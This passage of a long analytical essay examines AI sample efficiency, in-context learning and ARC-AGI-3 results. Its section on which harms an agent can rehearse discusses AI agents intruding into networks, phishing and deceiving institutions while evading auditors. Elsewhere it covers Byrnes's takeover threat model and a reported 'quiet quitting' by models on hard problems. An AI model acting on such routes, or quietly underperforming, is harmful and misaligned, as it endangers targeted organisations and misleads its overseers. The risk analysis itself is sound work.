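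An agent that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts, on average, to see its first success. Those attempts might take an afternoon on copies of a software project, but they would take four centuries in a constituency that votes every four years. The agent could work in many constituencies at once, but constituencies differ, and campaigns copy each other's tactics.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't solve the problem either. For most tasks, he says, the internet contains commentary and advice but no record of anyone performing the task step by step. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work. Training a model on commentary and advice about other tasks is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games, and greater efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. He also doesn't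 think a simulator can supply the missing data, because how customers or voters will react depends on preferences that nobody knows, and that in some cases don't exist until someone makes them an offer.

Reed calls part of this a guess, and "zero" is surely too strong. Trial transcripts, negotiation records and political memoirs contain many of the moves people made, and human lawyers learn a lot by reading. But his point holds for the feedback, because a memoir can describe what the winner did but not what would have happened if they had acted differently.

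### What "a millionth" compares

Behind all this is Patel's claim that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million words,}$$

which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He says that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, the 15 trillion used for Llama 3 is 75,000 times, and it takes 200 trillion to reach a million. So "a millionth" belongs near the top of his own range.

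The ratio also compares how much data each learner took in, whereas sample efficiency depends on how much data a learner needs to reach a given level. Some of the extra text gave the frontier model a working knowledge of medicine, tax law and dozens of languages, which an 18-year-old doesn't have.

Comparisons of single skills avoid this problem. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even if the teenager's previous 16 years all count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but models trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't use one for complex, open-ended work.

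One common objection is that people start with the results of evolution, while a network starts from random numbers. Patel answers that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to hold a trained network's weights. (Three billion base pairs at two bits each is about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point.) He thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards, and that each brain still does its own training. This seems right, but it changes what the gap consists of without making it smaller, because a developer who wants human efficiency still has to find those settings and goals.

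Patel's argument is harder to make if sensory data is included. Counting everything a child sees, hears and feels, he puts the human total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, Llama 3's training text is only 150 times larger. He replies that this data can't be what makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent. But a blind child still has hearing, touch and movement, so the example shows only that no single sense is essential. He also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is doubtful for anyone who grew up among signers, since signed conversation is also language. The gap could be a factor of hundreds or hundreds of thousands, depending on what one counts, and a risk argument shouldn't rest on the exact figure.

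Prior knowledge accounts for some of the remaining gap. An experienced programmer picks up a new programming language quickly because she already knows three others. Patel objects that a pre-trained model also knows a great deal, yet developers still hire hundreds of experts to teach it each new skill. But his objection is about learning through changes to the weights. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool straight away if the manual is in its context window, so the gap is much smaller when learning from context is counted.

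### Why a bigger model would not close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters (another name for weights), so one might hope that another factor of 20 would bring human efficiency. He uses a scaling law to argue that it wouldn't. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the law in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

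$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

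For a childhood's worth of words the data term is

$$\frac{410.7}{(2\times10^{8})^{0.28}} \approx 1.95,$$

and for 15 trillion tokens it is about 0.08. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term of the law. Even with infinitely many, a model trained on 200 million tokens would have a loss of $1.69 + 1.95 = 3.64$. One with 5 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.79. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect choosing, about 38 in the first case and 6 in the second.

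Patel says that infinite parameters would cut the data needed for a given loss by a factor of only about ten, and a few lines of algebra bear him out. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. When a developer divides a fixed budget between the two as well as possible, the parameter term comes out at $b/a \approx 0.82$ times the data term. Removing the parameter term therefore lets the data term grow to 1.82 times its size at the same loss, and the data can shrink by a factor of

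$$\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} \approx 1.82^{\,3.57} \approx 8.5.$$

The factor of 8.5 is more reliable than the value of 1.95. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to training runs of roughly 5 to 500 billion tokens, so 200 million and 15 trillion are both far outside the range they measured. Later refits have also changed the constants. The value of 1.95 is therefore only an illustration. The factor of 8.5 depends only on the two exponents. If both were 0.35, for example, it would be about 7.

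The calculation shows that making today's kind of model bigger won't let it learn from as little text as a child gets. A different learning algorithm might, which the scaling law doesn't cover. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", but the law can't quite show that, because it measures text prediction. People are bad at predicting text, and an 18-year-old might have a terrible loss and still hold down a job.

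### Training is paid for once

The main reply to Patel is that models do learn inefficiently, but that this matters little. It would never be worth teaching a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer, but a model can read them all, and every copy then has the skill. If teaching a skill cost, say, \$100 million and the copies used it in a billion sessions, the training would add ten cents to the cost of each session. On this view, the efficiency that matters is how quickly a model learns within a session, which Patel agrees has clearly been improving.

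On Patel's podcast in August 2026 (episode *Ryan Greenblatt*), Greenblatt estimated that a current model such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 can spend an hour or less on a large, unfamiliar codebase and understand it about as well as a person does after a few weeks. He said the model's understanding then levels off, well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. He thought Anthropic's models from 2024 and early 2025 reached perhaps what a person understands after one day. These are an expert's impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that models are getting better at understanding new material without updating their weights, which is a substitute for learning on the job.

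Greenblatt thinks developers can train this ability directly by building many environments in which an agent has to work out its situation, cope with limited resources and recover from its own mistakes. He thinks an agent that had mastered enough of them could learn a job at the chip manufacturer TSMC, even if none of the environments resembled it. Patel doubts the skill would transfer that far. He said a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt answered that a quick learner with time to practise and talk to people would do pretty well.

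An anecdote about graduates can't settle how far models generalise, but Greenblatt has somewhat better evidence from tasks that are hard to check, such as writing essays. He finds it difficult to name one on which models haven't improved a lot since GPT-4, although developers can't train on such tasks nearly as easily as on code. Patel points to Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. If skill doesn't transfer even from short tasks to long ones, he asks why it would transfer from office exercises to founding a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and both men treat the extent of transfer as an open empirical question.

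They also disagree about what holds progress back. If Patel is right that each skill takes hundreds of experts, then new abilities will appear mainly where someone pays experts to teach them, and nobody is paying experts to teach AI to deceive a government ministry. Greenblatt believes that developers have improved their practice environments mostly by learning how to design them and by having AI build them. He guesses that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computation as on data. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that an input can be indispensable even if it is a small share of spending, but Greenblatt claimed only that the most recent increases in expert data hadn't mattered much.

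### If a model learned as well as a person

Greenblatt's estimate that one training run of $10^{27}$ operations contains 3,300 human lifetimes depends on his figure of about $3\times10^{23}$ operations per lifetime, which is very uncertain. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* describes a similar estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who multiplied $10^{15}$ operations a second by 30 years (about $10^9$ seconds) to get $10^{24}$. With her figure, the run contains 1,000 lifetimes. The rate of $10^{15}$ comes from a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to that report, this rate is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and the chance that more than $10^{21}$ operations a second are needed is under 10%. At $10^{21}$, a lifetime would take $10^{30}$ operations, 1,000 times as many as the training run.

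In their August conversation, Patel and Greenblatt looked up how much computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and found about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, the same as Greenblatt's estimate for a human lifetime. If that estimate is roughly right, developers matched a lifetime's computation six years ago and got a system far less capable than an adult, so GPT-3 must have lacked something other than raw computation. Greenblatt estimates that training Mythos took a little over a thousand times as much, which is close to the $10^{27}$ in his comparison.

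Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) raises ability by about one standard deviation on the human scale, "with big error bars". The estimate is based partly on how successive OpenAI models did in programming contests and a mathematics exam. A factor of 3,300 is about three and a half tenfold steps. A model that used those operations as well as a person does would therefore be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average person, at the level of the best one in 4,000 or so, which is impressive but hardly "vastly superhuman". The same piece also uses the correlation between brain size and IQ to estimate two to six standard deviations per step, which would mean 7 to 21 in total, beyond any human who has ever lived.

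Greenblatt's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the higher rate. He started from the best human learners rather than the average, and a model could spend its 3,300 lifetimes on different professions and then run as many copies. But the model would need something to learn from in each lifetime, and Reed's objection applies here because even a perfectly efficient student of election campaigns can see only the campaigns that take place.

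### Which harms an agent can rehearse

Patel applies his test to jobs. Applied to harmful activities, it gives roughly this division:

| Activity | Can a developer copy and reset it? | When is the result known? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malicious code | Yes | Minutes |
| Breaking into a common type of system | Yes, on test networks | Hours |
| Sending deceptive emails to steal passwords | Partly, since recipients differ | Hours to days |
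| Winning a lawsuit | No | Months to years |
| Swinging an election | No | Months to years |
| Deceiving an institution for a long time | Only with simulated staff | Months, or never |

Like coding, breaking into computer networks is well suited to training by repeated practice. Success is easy to check, most organisations run the same few operating systems and programs, and a test network can be reset in seconds. If models learn to clone Slack for computer-use training, they can presumably clone a company's login system too. Models need many attempts to learn, which makes this training expensive but doesn't prevent it. Agents have already broken into real organisations, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

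Unlike a practice range, a live target has defenders who react, as Amazon does when it blocks bots. The agent also can't train on a thousand copies of the network it is attacking, so it has to learn the layout during the session, much as it would with an unfamiliar codebase. For short intrusions, then, poor sample efficiency during training looks like a secondary gap.

By contrast, an agent trying to deceive an institution for months gets only one attempt. Auditors and colleagues change their behaviour as it goes on, and discovery may end the attempt and alert every other institution. The agent could practise on simulated officials, but if Reed is right about preferences, it would learn how the simulation reacts rather than how real officials do. Difficulty learning from little data could well block this route to dangerous autonomy, unless skills transfer as widely as Greenblatt expects.

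Greenblatt's second answer is that an AI might not need politics. He and Patel compared it to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns, when skill at handling Parliament would hardly matter. AI systems that were extremely good at designing chips, robots and factories could transform the world while people lost track of what was happening inside the new economy. But an AI couldn't rehearse much of that work either. A new chip factory takes years to build, and a manufacturing process produces results only as fast as its machinery runs. The argument is strongest for research that happens entirely in software.

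The line between the two groups could also move without any new learning algorithm. Patel notes that companies currently throw away most of what their models encounter in use, including the models' mistakes in real organisations. A company whose models worked on thousands of lawsuits or local campaigns a year couldn't replay any of them, but with its customers' permission it could train on all of them. Reed thinks such wide deployment is the only way to get the data. If so, a widely used model might slowly learn from its customers the skills that an isolated model can't rehearse.

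## Steven Byrnes's thought experiment on learning a new field from a textbook

Greenblatt estimates that a model can read an unfamiliar codebase in an hour and then work on it competently. If so, perhaps it doesn't need to change its weights to learn a job. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks this works only because the model already has the concepts the code uses. In 2026 he proposed a thought experiment in which it wouldn't have them. Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from the training text, then train a language model from scratch. They put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the context window and ask the model tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, to see whether it can take the ideas further.

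Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote.

Linear algebra deals with vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers that turn one vector into another). It suits the thought experiment because its concepts depend heavily on each other. For example, an eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks but leaves on the same line, a definition that means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix does. A student's brain changes over weeks of study, so a sentence that was gibberish in the first week makes sense in the fourth, but a frozen model's weights are the same on the last page as on the first. Byrnes doesn't think better documents would help, even the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed the theory of matrices in the 1800s.

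### How many steps fit into one pass

Today's language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. To choose the next token, the model runs once through the stack, which is called a forward pass. At each layer $l$ and each position $t$ in the text, it computes a list of temporary numbers called activations:

$$h_t^{(l)} = f_l\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\right)$$

The weights determine the function $f_l$. A layer can use information from any earlier position, but only what the layer below computed there, so information moves up the stack and forward through the text, never down. A model with 80 layers can do at most 80 layers' worth of sequential work in one pass, whether its context holds one sentence or a million tokens. A longer text increases only the amount of work it can do in parallel.

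Byrnes argues that some ideas have to be worked out one after another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an 80-layer model needs 30 layers to work out from the textbook what a matrix is and 30 more to work out how to multiply two of them. It then has 20 layers left for eigenvectors and the question it is supposed to answer. A model trained on linear algebra recognises a matrix almost at once and can spend most of its layers on the question.

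The model keeps the activations from earlier positions in a key-value cache. But only layers 60 and above can use what layer 59 computed earlier in the text, so the lowest layers still start from little more than the words themselves.

Results from the top of the stack can reach the bottom only if the model writes them down. It picks a token and adds it to the text, and the first layer reads that token on the next pass. This loses a lot of information. Llama 3, in its version with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 8,192 activations per position at each layer. At 16 bits each, the activations at the top take up about 131,000 bits, but a choice among 128,000 tokens conveys at most

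$$\log_2(128{,}000) \approx 17 \text{ bits}.$$

Models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, but Byrnes thinks this wouldn't solve the problem. He regards the reasoning as more text for the model to read, like the textbooks. On every pass, the model has to start from scratch with the books and its own notes, and understand enough of them within that pass to write something useful. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

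### Copying someone who learns

Byrnes also argues that a model trained to imitate a learner doesn't acquire the learner's ability to learn. His example is the deep Q-network, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games by trial and error, adjusting its weights as it played. Suppose a transformer learns to predict every move such a network makes as the network goes from hopeless to good at Breakout. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to keep improving for another ten million moves, as the Q-network might, or to find strategies far better than any in its training data.

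The original improved because a program changed its weights millions of times, with each change building on the ones before. The frozen copy would have to reproduce these updates in its activations. One reader estimated that a model with $D$ layers can imitate at most about $D$ of them in a single pass. Similarly, Byrnes thinks language models can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but not the process by which they change.

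Some researchers claim to have done what Byrnes says is impossible. Their method, algorithm distillation, trains a transformer on records of another system's learning, and they report that the transformer then improves within its context window. Byrnes replies that it may only have picked up the other system's best strategy. He suggests cutting off the records long before the other system gets good and checking whether the transformer ever beats the best score it saw. One commenter thought he had found such a case but withdrew the claim after rereading the graph. Another said he had built a small recurrent network that imitated a learning rule for a simple gambling game over 50 rounds and then kept learning until the 100th. That is far short of millions of updates, but it suggests that a frozen network can carry a simple learning rule a little beyond its training.

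Byrnes accepts that a future language model might match what a group of brilliant people could achieve in one minute, but he is sure it couldn't match what they would achieve in 100 years sealed off from the world, including founding new sciences. Most harmful operations, like most jobs, fall between the two, and his argument doesn't establish where context stops being enough.

### The case for learning in context

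In a long exchange with Byrnes about the textbook experiment, one reader agreed that current models would fail it but thought continued scaling could plausibly produce models that succeed.

Written reasoning, he pointed out, removes the limit on serial steps. A model with 80 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to 800,000 layer-steps in sequence, because each token can depend on everything the model did before. Take the calculation

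$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\ 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

A model that had never seen a matrix could follow the textbook's rule one product at a time, write down $2\times1+1\times1=3$ for each row, and notice that the answer lies on the same line as the original vector. It would have found an eigenvector using only school arithmetic. Byrnes accepts that a model can in principle carry out any computation this way, but says it could do so without understanding the computation. The example fits his objection too, because following a rule is much easier than understanding what eigenvectors are useful for.

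The reader also argued that stored activations can do part of the work of changed weights. Suppose the model has written a good plain-language explanation of a matrix. When it reads that explanation back, even the lower layers can form a useful representation of the idea, and every later position can look it up. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, study how models pick up new patterns from context with no weight update, and a line of algebra shows why the two can be equivalent. Suppose one part of a layer multiplies a list of activations $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and the context shifts $a$ by an amount $d$. Then

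$$W(a+d)=\left(W+\frac{W d\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\right)a.$$

For that token, adding the context has exactly the same effect as changing the weights. But the identity holds for any shift $d$, helpful or not, so it doesn't show that the model will produce a helpful one. The effect also disappears when the text leaves the context window.

Third, he argued that reinforcement learning could train the skill directly. Developers could reward a model for writing explanations that help it later, such as analogies suited to its own lower layers. They could also reward it for detecting that it hasn't understood a passage and trying another explanation. Byrnes's claim that no possible text would work is hard to establish, since he would have to rule out every text, including ones a model writes for itself.

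There is some evidence that transformers can learn unfamiliar meanings from context when developers train them to. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on arithmetic problems in which the symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next, so the model had to work out each symbol's meaning from how it interacted with the others. The transformers reached near-perfect accuracy and could also handle algebraic groups (sets with a rule for combining their members) that weren't in the training data. But these problems involved only one level of new meaning, while linear algebra has many levels that build on each other.

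The reader conceded that learning this way might be "really messy and extremely inefficient", that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach a model to do it, and that developers might need purpose-built learning algorithms after all. After thinking it over, he also found a sufficiently good text a bit less plausible than he had at first. But he noted that human progress in linear algebra was also inefficient and consisted mostly of a handful of important contributions.

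His last argument, the most relevant to danger, was that automating AI research might not require a model to learn anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, which models know from training, and plenty of easy improvements remain. If he is right, a system could fail Byrnes's test and still greatly speed up AI research.

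### Models with a subject missing

No published experiment matches Byrnes's design exactly, but three projects from 2026 withheld a subject from a model and then tested it on that subject.

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) come closest in *LittleLearner*. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages, keeping only material for American elementary school, up to Grade 5, and trained a 5-billion-parameter model on the resulting 88 billion tokens. They also trained a matching model on unfiltered pages. The filtering removed enough advanced material that the restricted model described Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces".

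They then tried to teach it higher-grade mathematics in context, giving it three worked solutions for each topic that they had written by hand. The examples helped modestly with elementary school problems and not at all with harder ones. Written explanations made no difference on either kind of problem. Increasing the model's size didn't help much. At 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters, it stayed at the bottom of the scale on Grade 8 problems, although larger versions did somewhat better on Grades 6 and 7, which overlap more with the arithmetic it knew.

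Byrnes would expect this result, but other explanations fit it too. Three examples contain far less than a textbook, and Li and colleagues warn that in-context learning may be weaker in a model of this size than in the largest models. They also gave the model a round of reinforcement learning with GRPO on unfiltered questions, which changed its weights. It improved only modestly on the higher-grade problems, while the same training helped the twin much more. Because this limited training didn't fix the failure, frozen weights alone can't explain it.

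Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, so it should never have seen a computer program. They showed models of this kind some Python functions and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models' correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

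Levine and colleagues suggest that this success shows some grasp of inverse functions. But the solution required changing only one character, and books on ciphers existed before 1931. Performance improved slowly with model size, so the result doesn't show a fixed limit. The model also knew some details of the Second World War, so the filter wasn't perfect. A stronger model would make a better test. In April the team planned to train one at the level of GPT-3, and estimated that enough old text exists to train one comparable to the original ChatGPT.

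In the third experiment, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026, *Nothing from Something*) taught models the size of GPT-2 to add and subtract single digits, but held back every problem that contained the number zero or had it as the answer. The models had seen the symbol only at the end of numbers such as 10. At test time they couldn't generalise to zero, though they could generalise to other digits held back in the same way. They improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and models that had first learned English needed about half as many.

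Zeng and colleagues' experiment tests unaided discovery rather than learning from a textbook, since the models had no explanation of zero to read. It is still a useful comparison, because a small change to the weights supplied a concept that the models hadn't worked out. All three experiments used models that were far smaller than the leading ones and had no long reasoning training. The results give Byrnes's prediction some support, but leave open whether a frontier model would fail his test.

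### What notes and long contexts can carry

In practice, developers want an agent to remember a client, a project and last week's mistakes, not to learn linear algebra from nothing. Besides saved notes and session summaries, which often work poorly for Patel, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes retrieval systems, which search a store of documents for relevant passages, and files of project instructions that coding agents load at the start of each session. In Context-Folding, developers train the agent to split off a subtask and keep only a short summary of the result, which cuts the text it must hold at once to about a tenth.

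Byrnes thinks these methods provide information but not understanding. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser sensor. The man could look up a safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he wouldn't know what a laser was.

The example is fair, but it has limited relevance to most work. An agent that notes that a client books deliveries by project already understands clients, deliveries and projects. Likewise, an intruder in a company's network mostly needs to remember passwords, the network's layout and which machines are monitored. The feel for an audience that Patel's editors picked up involves no new concepts either, but it is hard to put into notes.

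Even when the information is in text, the model has to find it and use it correctly. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) tested this without changing any weights, by giving models equal amounts of textbook material selected in different ways. Random passages from the right book, or passages from the same chapter, sometimes made no difference or lowered the score. Selecting relevant propositions worked better, and adding questions and answers about missing proof steps raised the score by a further 1.84 points. Petty et al. (2026) studied problems that a model has to solve from a specification in its context window. On hard problems they found "quiet quitting", which users may miss if they don't read the model's full output.

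New material can also interfere with old material in the context window. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models had to learn, from context alone, to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written sources. Once Kalamang was introduced, the models lost much of their ability to translate Manchu. The researchers largely restored it with a design that lets some of the weights change during use.

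None of this measures whether an agent with saved notes gets better at its job. A direct test would give an agent a series of related tasks and compare its score on task $k$ when it has its notes from the earlier ones with its score when it has none:

$$G_k = s_k(\text{with notes}) - s_k(\text{without notes}).$$

If $G_k$ keeps rising, the agent is improving through its notes, even though its weights stay the same. If it jumps after the first task and then levels off, the notes have supplied little beyond a few useful facts. Repeating the same tasks with a newer model wouldn't show whether the agent improves through its notes, because any improvement might come from the model.

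Such measurements were still scarce in 2026. Parth Asawa, a Berkeley doctoral student who works on continual learning benchmarks, complained in a talk that researchers discuss how smart agents are but not how much they learn. He covered ways to measure learning, including how efficiently an agent queries a database and what happens when the pattern it has learned changes. He also discussed memory failures. Without results from tests like these, claims that scaffolds can or can't already let agents improve over months rest mostly on users' impressions.

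Developers could also train models to take better notes. *When Memories Get Good* proposes having a model finish a task and write notes, which developers then give to fresh copies of the model attempting the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward depends on how well the copies do, with a small penalty for long notes. This is close to what Byrnes's critic had in mind. It requires many practice tasks but no new kind of model, so it should help most with skills that developers can already have models practice.

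### The danger Byrnes expects

In early 2026, Byrnes told Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, that if he had to put a number on the chance of AI catastrophe, he would choose 90%. But he doesn't expect it to come from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", a different kind of AI that would learn as people do, building up new knowledge over a lifetime.

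Byrnes thinks such a system would also have different motives. He argues that language models tend to do what a person would do because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text, whereas the human brain gets its abilities from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world. He expects an artificial system built on those principles to pursue its goals by whatever means work, and to be a "ruthless sociopath" unless someone works out how to give it something like human social instincts. He therefore thinks the worst danger will not arrive until somebody invents a system with the missing ability.

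Scott Alexander questions how different that system would be. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of language models and AGI would be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning too. If the common ancestor is recent, the missing ability might be an addition to today's models.

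Byrnes makes only a limited claim about the safety of language models themselves. He told Liron that they couldn't wipe out humanity and then run the world on their own, which he called reassuring "a little bit". When Liron suggested that a system might do enormous damage without any original ideas, Byrnes treated that as a separate issue and encouraged people to work on it. A model that can't extend linear algebra might still be able to break into a hospital's network, because the techniques for that are already in its training data, and Byrnes has no argument that it couldn't.

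Liron said that using Claude Code had made him slightly less worried, because it was so capable and still did what he asked. Byrnes expects the systems he fears to have a quite different disposition, so developers would learn little about how those systems would behave even from years of experience with obedient language models.

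## ARC-AGI-3 and puzzles whose rules must be discovered

In Byrnes's thought experiment, the model gets a textbook. François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, tests nearly the opposite case with puzzles that use only very simple concepts, such as objects and obstacles, but don't tell the player the rules. Scores on his newest test rose from below 1% to almost 100% in about six months.

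### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how skilled it already is. With enough training data or hand-written rules, a developer can get a very high score on a fixed task such as Go, so the score may reflect the developer's effort more than the system's intelligence. A test of intelligence therefore has to limit what the test-taker knows in advance and measure what it can do with a little experience. His measure is close to what Patel means by sample efficiency, but Chollet also wants tasks that nobody could have prepared for.

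Each puzzle in his first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the one rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed outline, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30.

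In May 2025, when critics cited ARC-AGI-2 as proof of the gap between models and people, models scored about 3% on it. That December, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 held the record for a commercial model at 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

The foundation doubts that such gains come from reasoning alone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a verification test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. After that, few test puzzles will be very different from ones the model has already seen.

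### A game without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what winning involves.

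The player has to explore to find out what the controls do, build a model of how the game works, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked for games that were too similar. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and was no more than half the length of two separate solutions combined.

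Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and share few mechanics with them. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of those 110, which it calls the semi-private set.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes, while thinking costs it nothing. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, its score for that level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

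A model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 therefore scores 1%, and one that takes twice the human number scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the fifth level has five times the weight of the first. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15=40\%$, while one that finishes all five but takes twice the baseline number of actions on each scores 25%.

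A low score can therefore mean either that an agent never understood the game or that it understood slowly. The difference matters for risk because slowness alone often wouldn't stop a break-in. But the foundation also stops a model that takes more than five times as many actions as humans on a level, so it counts very slow learners as failures.

Ten members of the public played each game for the first time at a testing centre in San Francisco. For each level, the foundation ranked the players who finished by how many actions they took and used the upper-median player's count as the baseline, for example the third of four or five. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games,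 so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves.

### A maze with guards

The public game tu93 is maze-like, with guards and moving patrols, but a new player sees only coloured cells and has to discover the rules by experimenting. The player can press a key and compare the screen before and after to see which shape moved. That shape is probably the one the player controls, and cells it can't enter are probably walls. After a few moves the player has a rough theory of how to get around, and then has to extend it to cover the guards and patrols.

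ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played the game tu93 with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to solve the maze, then a second for the rules of combat and a third for the movements of the patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen, so it could tell when its theory was wrong.

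The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats this as the joint performance of a model and its software. In ARC Prize's regular tests, Astra can't run code, but it can keep notes, and it invented a shorthand for them. In another game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 it was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. The shorthand was new, but the concepts it recorded are familiar.

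### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from an April revision of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers \$2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best score at launch was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and that Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. At the time, the foundation used the second-best of the ten players as its baseline, a stricter standard.

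Other developers' models reached similar scores within weeks of Astra's release. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, but its GPT-6 entry matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores are probably comparable with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%.

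Smaller models are still far behind on ARC-AGI-3, including some that do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and 0.42%. Being able to work out a rule from supplied examples is evidently not enough to find the rules of an unfamiliar game.

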